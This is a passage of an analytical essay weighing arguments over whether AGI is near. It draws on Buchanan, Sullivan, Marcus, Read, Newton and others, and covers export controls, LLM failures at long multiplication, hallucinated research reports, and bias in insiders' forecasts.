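As national security adviser, Sullivan had talked to the heads of all the frontier labs, and to investors, academics and technologists who doubted the labs' claims. He told The Cognitive Revolution that powerful AI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility" and that governments had to plan for it, but he didn't think it was inevitable by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. After reading Kokotajlo's scenario "AI 2027", he shared it widely and called people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists told him it was totally credible, and others said it was less so.

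He sorted the issues into four categories, each with opportunities as well as risks:

- **Security:** criminals or terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and rival states gaining a military advantage.
- **Economics:** lost jobs, and wealth and power concentrated in a few hands.
- **Society:** misinformation and alienation.
- **Existential questions:** humans losing control of AI, or superintelligence transforming life for the better.

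Sullivan said he took the last category seriously but found it "too imponderable at the moment". He preferred to start with the dangers he could describe concretely, hoping governments would build skills they could later apply to the bigger ones. Labenz pointed out that this order depends on having enough time. Sullivan answered that he would recommend the same work even if the "AI 2027" forecast were right. That is reasonable for defenses against hackers, which would be useful in any case, but less convincing for the control of superintelligent systems, where practice on smaller problems might not carry over.

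His worries about China went well beyond AI. He pointed to subsidized exports that undercut foreign manufacturers, and to Beijing's pressure on the National Basketball Association in 2019 after a team manager supported protesters in Hong Kong. He also mentioned malware that Chinese hackers had planted in American infrastructure, and a very large military buildup. He still expected the two countries to coexist indefinitely. His policy was "managed competition", in which each side competes hard but keeps talking so that the rivalry doesn't become a war. He doubted that any "grand bargain" between Washington and Beijing could end the competition. The grand bargain Buchanan later proposed was with industry.

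Both men favored export controls and talks with China, and both feared that the Pentagon would adopt AI too slowly. But Buchanan called his own view of the controls "maximalist", whereas Sullivan had to weigh them against other interests and wanted a "small yard" of restricted technologies behind a "high fence". Although both had worked in the White House, they also disagreed about timing. Buchanan expected transformative AI before the end of the decade, while Sullivan, who had deliberately consulted skeptics, wouldn't commit to 2030.

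### What they could see from the White House

Buchanan's government role gives his testimony some weight, but how much depends on what he could see that outsiders couldn't. He told Practical AI that the government lacked the built-in knowledge of AI that it had of nuclear weapons or satellites, because it wasn't paying for the research. He told ChinaTalk that for nearly his whole time in the White House, staff couldn't use the new AI tools on government computers, even on unclassified networks.

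Much of the evidence Buchanan has cited in public came from the AI companies. OpenAI published the scaling laws, Google reported on Big Sleep, and Anthropic reported the 500 flaws, the Chinese hackers and the need for 50 gigawatts. His example of AI speeding up its own development was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that found a better way to do a calculation used in training models. The companies may have reported this accurately, but they chose what to publish. DARPA's contests and the tests the AI Safety Institute ran on some models before release are exceptions. Buchanan may also have read classified intelligence about China, which readers cannot assess.

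He is less independent now than he was when Klein introduced him. By late 2025 he was advising AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, as he disclosed in the essay and on both podcasts. The essay argues that the government should help such companies get more electricity, hire more skilled immigrants and improve their security. But he was already arguing in 2020 that computing power was important, so that belief can't have come from his work for Anthropic.

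Buchanan also has a record to defend. He told ChinaTalk that many of the hypotheses he brought to the White House in 2021 had come true, and that he wouldn't change much. The mistakes he admitted were all cases of doing too little. He said the 2022 rule should have measured how much computing a chip does for its size, as the 2023 version did. Officials should have restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, sooner, and they could have blocked chip-making machines outright instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese. When Schneider mentioned a chart showing that exports of chip-making equipment had doubled after the controls began, Buchanan treated this as an argument for stricter ones.

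He also addressed DeepSeek's success, saying that the company trained all its models on smuggled or stockpiled American chips and that it acknowledged a shortage of computing power in a December 2025 paper. That admission is good evidence that chips matter, but the smuggling suggests that the controls didn't keep all the chips out of China. If Chinese failures show that the controls work, and Chinese successes show only that some chips got through, it is hard to say what result would count against the policy.

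### What a few months' lead is worth

Marcus doubted that reaching AGI a few months before China would matter much. He asked whether a six-month lead would bring some "undefeatable superweapon" or just a modest rise in GDP. He also expected rivals to copy almost immediately anything others could do with language models.

The best reply is in Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They say the value of a lead depends on how far AI progress goes and how easily others can catch up. They add a third question, whether China is really racing for the frontier, which gives eight possible worlds. The first two questions matter most for Marcus's objection:

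| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **AI reaches superintelligence** | Even a narrow lead could be decisive, perhaps permanently | The lead is short, but the leader has time to strengthen its defenses |
| **AI progress levels off for a while** | A long contest over innovation, with lower stakes | Spreading the technology matters more than inventing it first |

Marcus expects slow progress and quick copying, which puts him in the bottom right. If he is right about both, he is right about the lead. But a government can't be sure of either, and if progress is fast (the top row), it has a reason to want to be ahead even where copying is easy. In Buchanan's cyber example, a country that had a much better tool than its rivals for six months could use it to find and repair flaws in many of its own systems before they obtained it, and would keep that benefit after they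 caught up.

Chasing a lead is also risky. Labenz compared the chip controls to the American oil embargo that came before Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that he had seen no sign of China deciding on war, that the controls were far narrower than an oil embargo, and that people who make this comparison also tend to say the controls don't work. Those two claims are more compatible than he suggested, since a policy can anger a rival without stopping it. Sullivan and Feldman themselves expect that if America reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would probably start racing overnight.

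Buchanan feared that two countries in a close race would cut corners, and told Practical AI that he wanted a lead big enough that the country ahead could "spend it on safety". But the lead he described belongs to several companies that also compete with each other. A lab that is a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of a domestic rival, so it can't slow down alone without losing its place. Buchanan said democracies would figure out whatever coordination and regulation they needed at home. He didn't say what that regulation would be, an omission much like the one Klein had complained about in March.

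## Skeptics who said the technology was not close

Marcus replied to Klein the day after the episode came out. He called Buchanan's definition of AGI reasonable but saw "almost zero chance" that such a system would arrive within two to three years.

Newton had used Marcus as his main example of an AI skeptic the previous December, and Marcus thought the portrayal was a caricature. He replied at the time in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that AGI will come, "just not soon", and that language models are overrated but already dangerous.

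Marcus, a cognitive scientist, discounted what AI companies said about AGI because their valuations depend on investors believing it is close. He also thought that current systems lacked four abilities that AGI would need. He had published the same list in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, and said that nobody had since found a principled solution to any of the four problems.

### Four missing abilities

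Marcus wanted AGI to apply an abstract rule reliably to new cases, however little they resemble the ones in its training. The idea goes back to his work with the psychologist Steven Pinker on how children learn verbs. In the early 1990s, he recalled in *Math is hard*, they argued that children learn irregular past tenses partly by similarity, but regular ones by a more abstract rule. A child who hears the made-up verb "to blick" can say "blicked" without knowing any verb like it. Marcus and Pinker thought the neural networks of the time could learn by similarity but couldn't learn the rule, and Marcus thinks later networks have the same weakness.

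AGI should also be able to reason over abstractions. Marcus mostly pointed to the unpredictable errors that language models make, but he also quoted a new article on analogies, in which GPT models did worse than people on most variations of familiar puzzles. In a typical puzzle, *abc* becomes *abd*, and the solver has to work out what *ijk* becomes. If the researcher shuffles the alphabet, someone who understands the rule "replace the last letter with the next one" can still apply it, but a model that has learned mainly from ordinary alphabets may go wrong.

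The next item on Marcus's list was keeping track of individuals and their properties without making things up. A model fails at this when it invents a birthplace for a real scientist. Marcus cited a rate of 33 percent for such "hallucinations" on one measure, but said the rate varied a lot between settings. He saw the same weakness in OpenAI's video generator, Sora, whose clips occasionally violate object permanence, for example when something passes behind a wall and never comes out.

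Marcus also argued that AGI should understand complex syntax and meaning, and cited a paper he had co-written as evidence. *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure are Not Represented by o3* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The model passed some basic tests but failed on "Escher sentences", such as "More people have been to Berlin than I have", which sound fine until one tries to work out what they mean. It also confused requests for ungrammatical sentences with requests for grammatical but nonsensical ones.

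Marcus asked for reliability on all four abilities, which is more than Buchanan's definition requires. Everyone misremembers facts, and plenty of people read an Escher sentence without noticing anything odd, so a system could make the same mistakes and still do almost any cognitive task a human can do. Marcus also set a high human standard. He thought AI might soon replace average people at some tasks, but not the best people within a few years.

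### Multiplying long numbers

Marcus illustrated the first ability with a grid of multiplication results for o1-mini, a smaller version of o1. Each cell stood for a pair of lengths, for instance a 20-digit number times a 19-digit one, and red cells marked failures. He wrote that a good scientific calculator would turn every cell green. (Most pocket calculators would actually round a 39-digit answer, but a few lines of code would get it exactly right.)

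Marcus didn't name the researchers. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, had described very similar tests the previous October in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts*. He found that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit numbers and o1 with numbers longer than nine digits.

Multiplying large numbers is a useful test because a model can't memorize all the answers. It might have seen some of the about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, but there are roughly 8 × 10³⁸ ways to pair a 20-digit number with a 19-digit one, so it needs a method. Deng argued that a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily move on to ten-digit numbers because the method is the same, but a model trained on numbers of up to nine digits typically can't. Marcus added that AI companies don't share their training data, so in most subjects outsiders can't tell whether a model has worked out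 an answer or repeated one.

But there is another way to fail on long numbers. *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, shows GPT-4 multiplying 423 by 567. It split each number into hundreds, tens and units, worked out nine small products, and added them up to get 239,841, which is right. The same method needs 380 small products for a 20-digit number times a 19-digit one. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly but occasionally slips on one of the products, and ignore any mistakes in the adding. Its chance of a correct answer is then:

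| Problem | Small products | One slip in 100 | One slip in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits × 4 digits | 16 | 85% | 98% |
| 9 digits × 9 digits | 81 | 44% | 92% |
| 20 digits × 19 digits | 380 | 2% | 68% |

A model that has learned the rule but sometimes makes mistakes in applying it would therefore also produce a grid that is green for short numbers and red for long ones. A sudden collapse in accuracy just beyond the longest numbers in the training data would be better evidence that the model hadn't learned the rule, but OpenAI hasn't fully disclosed that data.

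One small experiment suggests that skipping steps was at least part of the problem. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *If we don’t build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win* asked o3-mini to explain a multiplication algorithm and then use it on 13-digit numbers. The model explained the algorithm, said that doing every step would take a long time, and gave a wrong answer. When the commenter told it to follow the algorithm anyway, it answered correctly. This was one attempt at one problem, but a model that couldn't apply the method would be unlikely to get a 26-digit answer right by luck.

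Zvi Mowshowitz, whose post the commenters were discussing, thought the test was unfair and asked, "Have you met a human trying to reliably multiply numbers?" Marcus's answer was that AGI shouldn't make arithmetic errors, and that a system this unreliable at arithmetic "will be this unreliable on everything else". The second claim is too strong, because o1 got about three-quarters of the AIME problems right and many capable people are very bad at long multiplication.

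A developer can also give the model a calculator, which solves the problem for an employer who needs correct invoices. It doesn't fully answer Marcus, who cared about arithmetic only as a clean test of generalization. A calculator won't help if the model also misapplies rules when it drafts a contract. One of Marcus's readers added that a person who can't multiply two long numbers knows to ask for a calculator, while a model often guesses.

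The calculator also supports part of Marcus's case. He has long favored hybrid, or "neurosymbolic", systems, which combine neural networks with software that follows explicit rules. A language model that calls a calculator is a simple hybrid. But if companies can build hybrids around their existing models, AGI could still arrive fairly soon even if language models are inadequate on their own.

### Solved at once, a slog, or never

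If the four abilities are missing, Marcus saw only three possibilities:

- Researchers solve everything at once. Hallucinations drop from about a third of answers to almost none, planning improves, and erratic errors disappear, all more or less overnight.
- Progress is a slog. Some of the problems get solved in the next two or three years and others take longer.
- AGI is impossible.

Marcus rejected the last possibility because he saw no reason to think that any of the problems was insoluble in principle. The first reminded him of a Sydney Harris cartoon in which two scientists study a blackboard of equations with a miracle in the middle. Karpf used the same joke against Klein in *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*. Marcus found the slog by far the most plausible. The problems remained unsolved after a quarter of a century and, by his count, half a trillion dollars of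 spending, so he doubted that they would all be solved in the next three years.

This is a good argument against expecting a perfectly reliable machine by 2028. It is weaker against Klein's forecast, because it leaves out the fairly ordinary possibility that error rates will fall gradually, with help from tools and automatic checks, until the systems are about as reliable as the people who do the work now. Such a system might meet Buchanan's definition even if none of Marcus's four problems had a principled solution.

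### GPT-4.5 and the doubts about scaling

Marcus also listed evidence that Klein and Buchanan never discussed. Much of it concerned GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had developed under the name Orion. The Wall Street Journal and Fortune had reported that Orion was behind schedule and disappointing. According to Marcus, OpenAI had meant it to be GPT-5 but gave it a lower number when it fell short. Reviews were very mixed, and the model cost far more to use than its competitors. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the investor Marc Andreessen had also made comments suggesting that pure scaling had reached diminishing returns.

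His other example was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Marcus wrote that it was 15 times the size of Grok 2 and that people generally found it disappointing. Mowshowitz noted in February that Grok 3 had taken first place on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, but it could lead its rivals and still improve on Grok 2 less than people expected from such a large increase in size.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that companies could reach AGI just by making standard models bigger. Klein should have raised it, because it would have surprised listeners who had heard only about steady improvement. But GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, and much of the optimism that winter came from reasoning models. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* described every major model from late 2023 to mid-2024 as no more than an incremental improvement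 on GPT-4, but reported that o1-preview solved all of the newsletter's text-based reasoning puzzles.

Reasoning models had limits too. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study from the same month, compared standard models such as GPT-4o with reasoning models such as o1 on tasks that included planning a calendar and finding a route. The benefit of extra reasoning varied from task to task and shrank as problems became more complex. Letting a model write more before answering didn't necessarily make it more accurate. These results support Marcus's expectation of uneven progress, but they don't show how quickly the next reasoning models would improve.

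Marcus also mentioned money. The Information had just reported that OpenAI hoped to charge $20,000 a month for its best agents. At $240,000 a year, an agent would have to do the work of a well-paid professional to be worth buying. He also thought bigger models might become prohibitively expensive while competition pushed prices down. That would threaten the companies' finances and eventually the research that depends on them.

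Finally, he pointed out that companies had been promising driverless cars for more than a decade, and most of the United States still didn't have them. That record is a fair reason to discount chief executives' predictions, but a weaker reason to doubt a test result that outsiders can repeat.

### What a Deep Research report can hide

Klein's best firsthand evidence was the Deep Research report on Madison's constitutional system. Marcus noted that some reviews of Deep Research were scathing and even the most favorable ones found no "signs of originality" in it. Colin Fraser told Marcus that o3 had "failed miserably" whenever he tested it on something verifiable. Fraser was trying to make it fail, so ordinary users would probably have had better results.

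In the passage Read quoted, Narayanan compared Deep Research to the first chatbots, whose fluent conversation had led people to underrate their limitations. A long report with headings and citations looks carefully researched. When a person writes one, the polish is some evidence of care, because sloppy researchers seldom manage it. A language model can produce the same polish whether or not its facts are right, so the polish isn't evidence that the report is accurate. The programmer Simon Willison, who thought the tool well worth exploring, similarly warned people not to fall for its "surface-level charm".

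If a ten-page report makes 100 factual claims and 97 are correct, a reader who doesn't know which three are wrong may have to check all 100. Citations make this quicker, as Read acknowledged, but they help less with a total or an average, because the reader would have to redo the count. The mathematician Daniel Litt asked Deep Research to go through 3,000 papers in the journal *Annals* and compile statistics on things like the authors' ages. According to Mowshowitz, the resulting report was wonderful but entirely hallucinated.

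Mowshowitz's impression was that the tool did well when he wanted a specific fact or a large amount of information, but badly on requests in between, which required judging what was important. Klein's question about Madison was largely of this kind, and even a reader who knows the subject may notice weak arguments more easily than wrong dates.

### Mollick and Klein

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at Wharton and writes about using AI, took a more modest position than Klein. He thought leaders and policymakers should at least consider AGI in the near future a real possibility. *Put On Your Waders* (2025) quotes him as writing in January that people weren't adequately preparing for "what even current levels of AI can do", let alone for the chance that the AI companies were right.

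Marcus replied that people in high places were already considering the possibility that AGI was imminent, and were neglecting the possibility that it wasn't. He wanted governments to hedge by funding research into methods other than scaling, and was dismayed that the episode hardly mentioned research while the Trump administration was cutting science. But he and Mollick disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Marcus had written in his reply to Newton that society should start preparing immediately if there was "even a 5% chance" he was wrong about diminishing returns, and Mollick's case for preparing hardly required a higher probability.

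Klein replied with his email about what Buchanan meant by humility. A fuller excerpt from The New York Times interview supports him, because it includes a sentence that Marcus had replaced with an ellipsis: before acting, a government needs "some understanding of what it is you're doing and why". Marcus updated his post to concede that Klein "may well be right", but he still thought the advice should apply to timing too.

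### What a quarter century of failure predicts

Marcus's forecast depends heavily on how long the problems have gone unsolved. Suppose we know only that a problem has lasted 25 years, and have no reason to think we are observing it at a special point in its history. The chance that someone solves it within the next three years is then 3 in 28, or about 11 percent.

An 11 percent chance of solving any one problem in three years is low, but Marcus needed all four to be solved, and the chance of that depends on whether they are connected. If they are independent, it is about 1 in 7,600, which can fairly be called "almost zero". If one breakthrough would solve them all, it is still 11 percent. Marcus's own account makes a connection fairly likely. He regards poor arithmetic as a sign of a general failure to learn abstract rules, so a method that fixed this failure should also help with reasoning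 and grammar.

Years are also a poor measure of effort. Few people were working on these problems in 2001, and most of the half-trillion dollars was recent. If researchers put in as much effort over the next three years as in all the previous years combined, the same rule gives 50 percent instead of 11. Neither figure is very reliable, but the gap between them shows that a problem's age is, by itself, weak evidence of how soon it will be solved.

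Within a few months of 2024, the point at which OpenAI's models began to struggle with multiplication rose from four-digit numbers to about nine-digit ones. Marcus acknowledged the improvement in a footnote but suspected that o1 had received special training in mathematics, which it may well have. He had similarly told Newton that models now correctly answered the examples he and Ernest Davis had published in 2020, presumably because those examples were in the training data, while the general weakness remained. But o1 can't have memorized the answers to all eight-digit multiplication problems, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁵ of them. It must have learned some procedure that worked on numbers it had never seen, which is a limited form of the ability Marcus said was missing.

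Models kept improving at multiplication, and by June 2026 three newer ones had got every product right in sanand0's *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test that stops at nine digits. Improvement doesn't always require a larger model. In the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, small models with up to 12 layers stayed below 1 percent accuracy on four-digit multiplication, but a two-layer model reached 99 percent after researchers trained it to keep running sums. Marcus had said the field needed new ideas rather than bigger models, and he was right about this task, though a small change in training was enough.

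## Critics who objected to the word AGI and to the reliance on insiders

Marcus accepted Buchanan's definition of AGI but disputed when it would arrive. Max Read, a journalist who publishes a newsletter about technology and culture, wanted other journalists to stop using the word. Still, he wrote in his reply to Klein that he found AI extremely useful for transcribing audio and was often annoyed by the smug dismissals he saw on the social network Bluesky. He hoped more people would use AI regularly, because they would learn where it goes wrong and stop thinking of it as an "unchallengeable godhead".

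### A word without a test

According to Read, AGI has no universal test and no widely accepted definition that isn't a tautology. Someone who says AGI is coming soon might mean that a superintelligence is about to emerge, that computers will do office jobs, or only that AI companies will stop losing money. Read also thought nobody could ever devise a proper test, because "intelligence" is a social and cultural concept whose meaning shifts, not a quantity a machine can have enough of.

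The last claim goes too far. Buchanan's definition refers to tasks, and researchers can check whether a system does a given task. They would first have to settle what the columns' definitions left open, as statisticians had to agree on who counts as unemployed. They hadn't done so by March 2025, so Read was right about the word as people were using it then.

Later events support him. In January 2026 the writer Robin Sloan declared that AGI had already arrived, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. Sloan emphasized the word "general". Earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo each had one purpose, whereas language models could do many things that nobody had individually trained them to do. He couldn't say which model had crossed the line. He also observed in *Winter Garden* that people in the industry seemed reluctant to claim the achievement and kept proposing new thresholds, perhaps because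 "it feels like more should have changed". Two people could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists, if one cares about the range of tasks and the other about how well the model does them.

Read objected even more to how the word "AGI" reduces a continuous process to a single moment. He wrote that it leaves people waiting for "a kind of eschatological product announcement", before which they can only prepare and after which they will have lost control. In his interview with Columbia Journalism Review, he compared that moment to Dr. Frankenstein throwing the switch. Read wanted journalists to cover the decisions that employers, universities and politicians are already making about how to use AI. He preferred to treat AI as a normal technology, an idea that other critics developed much further.

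This criticism is only partly fair to the columnists. Klein told his listeners that much of what he was describing was "already here, right now", and Roose worried about existing systems too. A gradual process can also have sudden effects. A law firm has little reason to hire fewer junior lawyers while someone must recheck every AI draft, but it has a strong reason once mistakes are rare enough that it can skip the check. But different occupations would reach that point in different years, which a single date for AGI doesn't show.

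### The hundred-billion-dollar definition

Read did find one numerical definition of AGI, in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. According to documents that OpenAI gave its investors, seen by the technology news site The Information, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems had the "capability" to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim.

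The clause makes some commercial sense, because a profit figure protects an investor better than a test of reasoning does. The agreement let OpenAI leave the partnership once it had AGI, so Microsoft would want to know that OpenAI could by then pay its early backers everything they could claim.

Profit is a poor measure of what a machine can do because it depends on prices, costs and competition. If several companies built systems that could do almost any cognitive task, they might undercut one another until none made much money. A company with a narrow product and no rivals could earn $100 billion without building anything that resembles AGI.

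The definition is also hard to check, even though it includes a number. OpenAI only needed systems capable of earning the money, and the documents left the declaration to the "reasonable discretion" of its board, which would have been judging a profit forecast. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has named a very different standard, "the world growing at 10 percent", which the AI Now Institute quotes in a 2025 report. Outsiders could check that figure, and reaching it would require AI to spread through the economy rather than just succeed in a laboratory demonstration.

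### Who gains from the word

Read told Columbia Journalism Review that journalists who say AGI is near help AI companies raise money and do Sam Altman in particular a large favor. He accepted that Klein and Roose were using the industry's own term, but thought reporters should keep some distance from the people they cover. In his view, reporters could stop using the term without denying that AI was powerful or might be profitable.

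The AI Now Institute was more worried about government. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because the promise of a technology that might solve anything can be used to justify almost any expense or harm. Its example was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concern about data centers' effect on the climate. He said people weren't going to coordinate well enough to solve climate change anyway, and AI had a better chance. The institute observed that people promising earlier technical fixes had to explain how the technology would solve the problem, but AGI's promoters don't.

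The institute also argued that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI systems affect their citizens. If the race seems to have a momentum of its own, regulating today's products looks pointless. In the same passage, the institute complained that Washington had acted as the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump. The two charges are consistent if it meant that governments failed to regulate AI while helping the industry through investment and executive orders.

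Klein is an odd target for this complaint, since he pressed Buchanan about what the government should be doing. But the institute also had in mind nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents fighting facial recognition in schools. They know a lot about the places where AI is used, but people who forecast AGI tend to treat them as bystanders to a change that engineers understand better. The report supports this with a paper in *Nature* that claimed an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists criticized the paper for overlooking systematic errors. This example shows why specialists should check AI's results. The institute would need other evidence, such as a rule that officials shelved because they expected AGI, to show that forecasts of AGI cause governments to neglect present harms.

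It also recalled the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. Officials hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate AI, but the program failed even by its own standards. That fear closely resembles the current fear of China. The program's failure is a reason to be wary of funding AI on the strength of a promise, although one failure with 1980s computers is weak evidence about what today's computers will do.

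A forecast can be both profitable and true, and critics have interests too. The magazine's interviewer asked Read whether journalists were reflexively skeptical because they didn't want AI to replace them. Read also had a grievance. Vox Media had licensed its articles to OpenAI, and its lawyers told him he could neither keep his article out of the deal nor learn how OpenAI would use it. He guessed the article was worth between $5 and $50 to the company.

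### The quarrel over "fake and sucks"

Critics had started arguing about journalists and AI three months before Klein's episode, when Newton sorted them into those who think AI "is fake and sucks" and those who think it "real and dangerous". Newton, in Platformer, attributed a chain of beliefs to the first camp:

- Language models can't become superintelligent, because they only make predictions and don't understand concepts as people do.
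- Making them larger has begun to bring diminishing returns.
- These limits are permanent.
- The industry will therefore probably never recoup what it has spent.

He accused this camp of focusing on what AI does worst while the people building it improved what it does best. He also borrowed the blogger Scott Alexander's description of the pattern. In this pattern, a critic finds a trivial task that a new model fails and says the task requires true intelligence. When the next model does the task, the critic finds another.

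Newton's complaint is fair about people who treat each failure as final. But someone can accept any one of his four points without accepting the next. Marcus, his main example, agreed about diminishing returns and still expected powerful AI eventually, and Newton admitted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly".

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and calls himself an AI skeptic, answered with a list. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* he described nine groups, one of which consisted entirely of Marcus:

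| Group | Main concern | Some members |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Models match patterns well but are weaker at reasoning and abstraction | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | Reproducing the surface of language isn't the same as understanding it | Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy |
| Critics of AI art and literature | Art expresses something human that a model only mimics | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig |
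| Education skeptics | Students may hand over the thinking that school should develop | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer |
| Scholars of technology and power | AI continues a history of technology as a tool of oppression | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender |
| "Neo-Luddites" | The business model and the effects on workers are bad | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant |
| Skeptics of AI doom | AI can do harm and needs rules, but won't kill everyone | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |
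| Technical skeptics | People should understand how models work and where they fail | Colin Fraser, Simon Willison |
| Gary Marcus | Scientific, economic and cultural objections together | Marcus |

According to Riley, only the neo-Luddites came close to thinking that AI was fake and sucked. When he pressed Newton on Bluesky to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton offered Zitron and Pivot to AI, a publication that Riley puts in the same group. Riley is a friend of Marcus and part of the movement he was categorizing, so he may have been generous. He also didn't estimate each group's size or readership.

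Most of these concerns don't depend on when AGI arrives. A teacher who fears that students will let a chatbot do their thinking has more to fear from a better chatbot, so evidence that AI is improving is no reason to dismiss her concern.

Newton's division also omits technology that is dangerous because it works badly. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf gave the example of ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that is supposed to locate gunfire for the police. In 2012 The New York Times reported worries about surveillance, which depended on the system working. By 2024 it was reporting an audit that found the system wasted New York police officers' time. Police departments had spent millions on a product with high error rates, and Karpf wrote that officers had harassed Black residents because of it. He thought generative AI worked better than ShotSpotter,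 but its makers also wanted it used in medicine, law and weapons.

Read concluded that the columns were really aimed at a mood on social media, where Roose complained of a "social penalty" for taking progress toward AGI seriously. Newton's principal skeptic didn't fit the label Newton gave him, Silver seemed to Read to be responding to two tweets, and Klein named no one. The mood existed, but even people who used the word "fake" didn't always mean what Newton took them to mean. One of Read's commenters, a self-described Luddite who worked in technology and had chosen an outfit with AI, used "fake" to describe an industry whose finances depended on language models turning into AGI.

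### From arguments to motives

By the end of March 2025, some replies criticized the journalists themselves. Zitron, in Where's Your Ed At's *Optimistic Cowardice*, accused Newton and Roose of "a cynical marketing campaign". He said Newton had hyped the metaverse and Roose had promoted a collection of penguin-themed NFTs (digital collectibles). Marcus, in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*, thought much of Roose's work read like marketing. He also complained that Newton and Roose had accepted everything Dario Amodei told them in an interview. Newton's boyfriend had recently gone to work for Amodei's company, Anthropic, and Newton assured listeners that there was no conflict of interest.

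Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* went further and speculated that Roose backs whichever rich and powerful people he expects to win. This guess about his character has no bearing on what AI models can do.

The journalists' record on earlier technologies is more relevant. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* recalled that in January 2024 Newton said he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about cryptocurrency. He said almost everything he had written about it was at best irrelevant and at worst about things that lost people a lot of money. He had trusted optimistic insiders before, and they had been wrong. Read wanted a prominent believer in AI to explain why it would transform the world when crypto hadn't. Klein had only asserted that AI was not like web3. Newton did mention that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, which partly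 answers Read because it shows that people want the product, though not that it will become AGI.

### What insiders know

People who work at frontier labs try new models before the public does, and they know which training methods have recently worked. This makes them good sources on the next model, but it helps them much less in predicting what will happen three years from now, because for that they must extrapolate like everyone else.

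Insiders also disagreed among themselves. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus named Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, along with Nadella and Andreessen, as insiders who saw diminishing returns in late 2024. All three had data that Marcus and Newton lacked. Nadella and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, both said that the field would probably need new breakthroughs. Yet in July, about five months before Nadella spoke, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who worked under him, had insisted that returns were not diminishing. None of this shows that insiders privately expected AGI to be far off, and Sutskever evidently saw another way to reach superintelligence, since he had left OpenAI to found a company devoted to building it.

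Klein heard from people who had chosen to approach him, which could make opinion look more uniform than it was. Suppose 300 of 1,000 well-informed people expect AGI within three years. If one in ten of them contacts a podcast host, and one in a hundred of the others does, the host receives 30 messages predicting AGI soon and 7 that don't. About 81 percent of the messages would predict AGI soon, although only 30 percent of the whole group expects it. These numbers are invented, but people who believe a huge change is imminent do have more reason to call a journalist. Labs presumably also attract people who already believe in their goals. Roose wrote that people at parties had asked him twice in one month whether he was "feeling the AGI", which suggests how often insiders heard the belief from one another.

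Karpf called executives' forecasts "load-bearing predictions", because they bring in the investment their companies depend on. Altman had said that his technology would solve all of physics. If it never does, he won't have to return any of the money, so he loses little by being wrong. Karpf proposed being less forgiving of wrong predictions the more powerful the people behind them are. That is a sensible way to decide whom to scrutinize, but not to estimate how likely a prediction is to come true.

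Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he usually ignored predictions that powerful AI was near when they came from labs that were raising money and trying to influence American policy. He made an exception for Jack Clark of Anthropic, who expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027, because Clark had written an excellent newsletter for years. A long public record is a better reason to trust someone than a job title, because readers can look up what the person said before.

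Roose's column also made Amodei's forecast sound more definite than it was. Roose wrote that Amodei expected systems much smarter than humans at almost everything within a year or two. A CNN newsletter quoted Amodei more fully from Roose and Newton's podcast. He was 70 to 80 percent confident that such systems would exist before the end of the decade, and his guess was 2026 or 2027.

Roose answered doubts about insiders with a financial stake by saying that independent experts such as Hinton and Bengio were saying similar things. But experts without a financial motive can still be bad at predicting dates. Karpf recalled that in 2016 Hinton wanted medical schools to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to replace them within five years. In a footnote, Riley described Bengio as close to the skeptics, and reported that he saw limits in current language models and thought AGI might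 come after breakthroughs elsewhere in AI. Someone with that view could still fear that the breakthroughs will come soon, but the view is not quite as confident as the one Klein's informants expressed.

### What researchers said when asked

Surveys avoid some of these problems because the organizers choose whom to ask. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report that included a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers. According to the AI Now Institute, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Roose had told his readers that some experts doubted AGI was imminent, which would understate the doubt among researchers if the survey is representative.

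But this question was about a method and didn't mention a date. A researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2028 could honestly have answered "very unlikely". It is also unclear whether respondents counted reasoning models, which were only a few months old, as a current approach.

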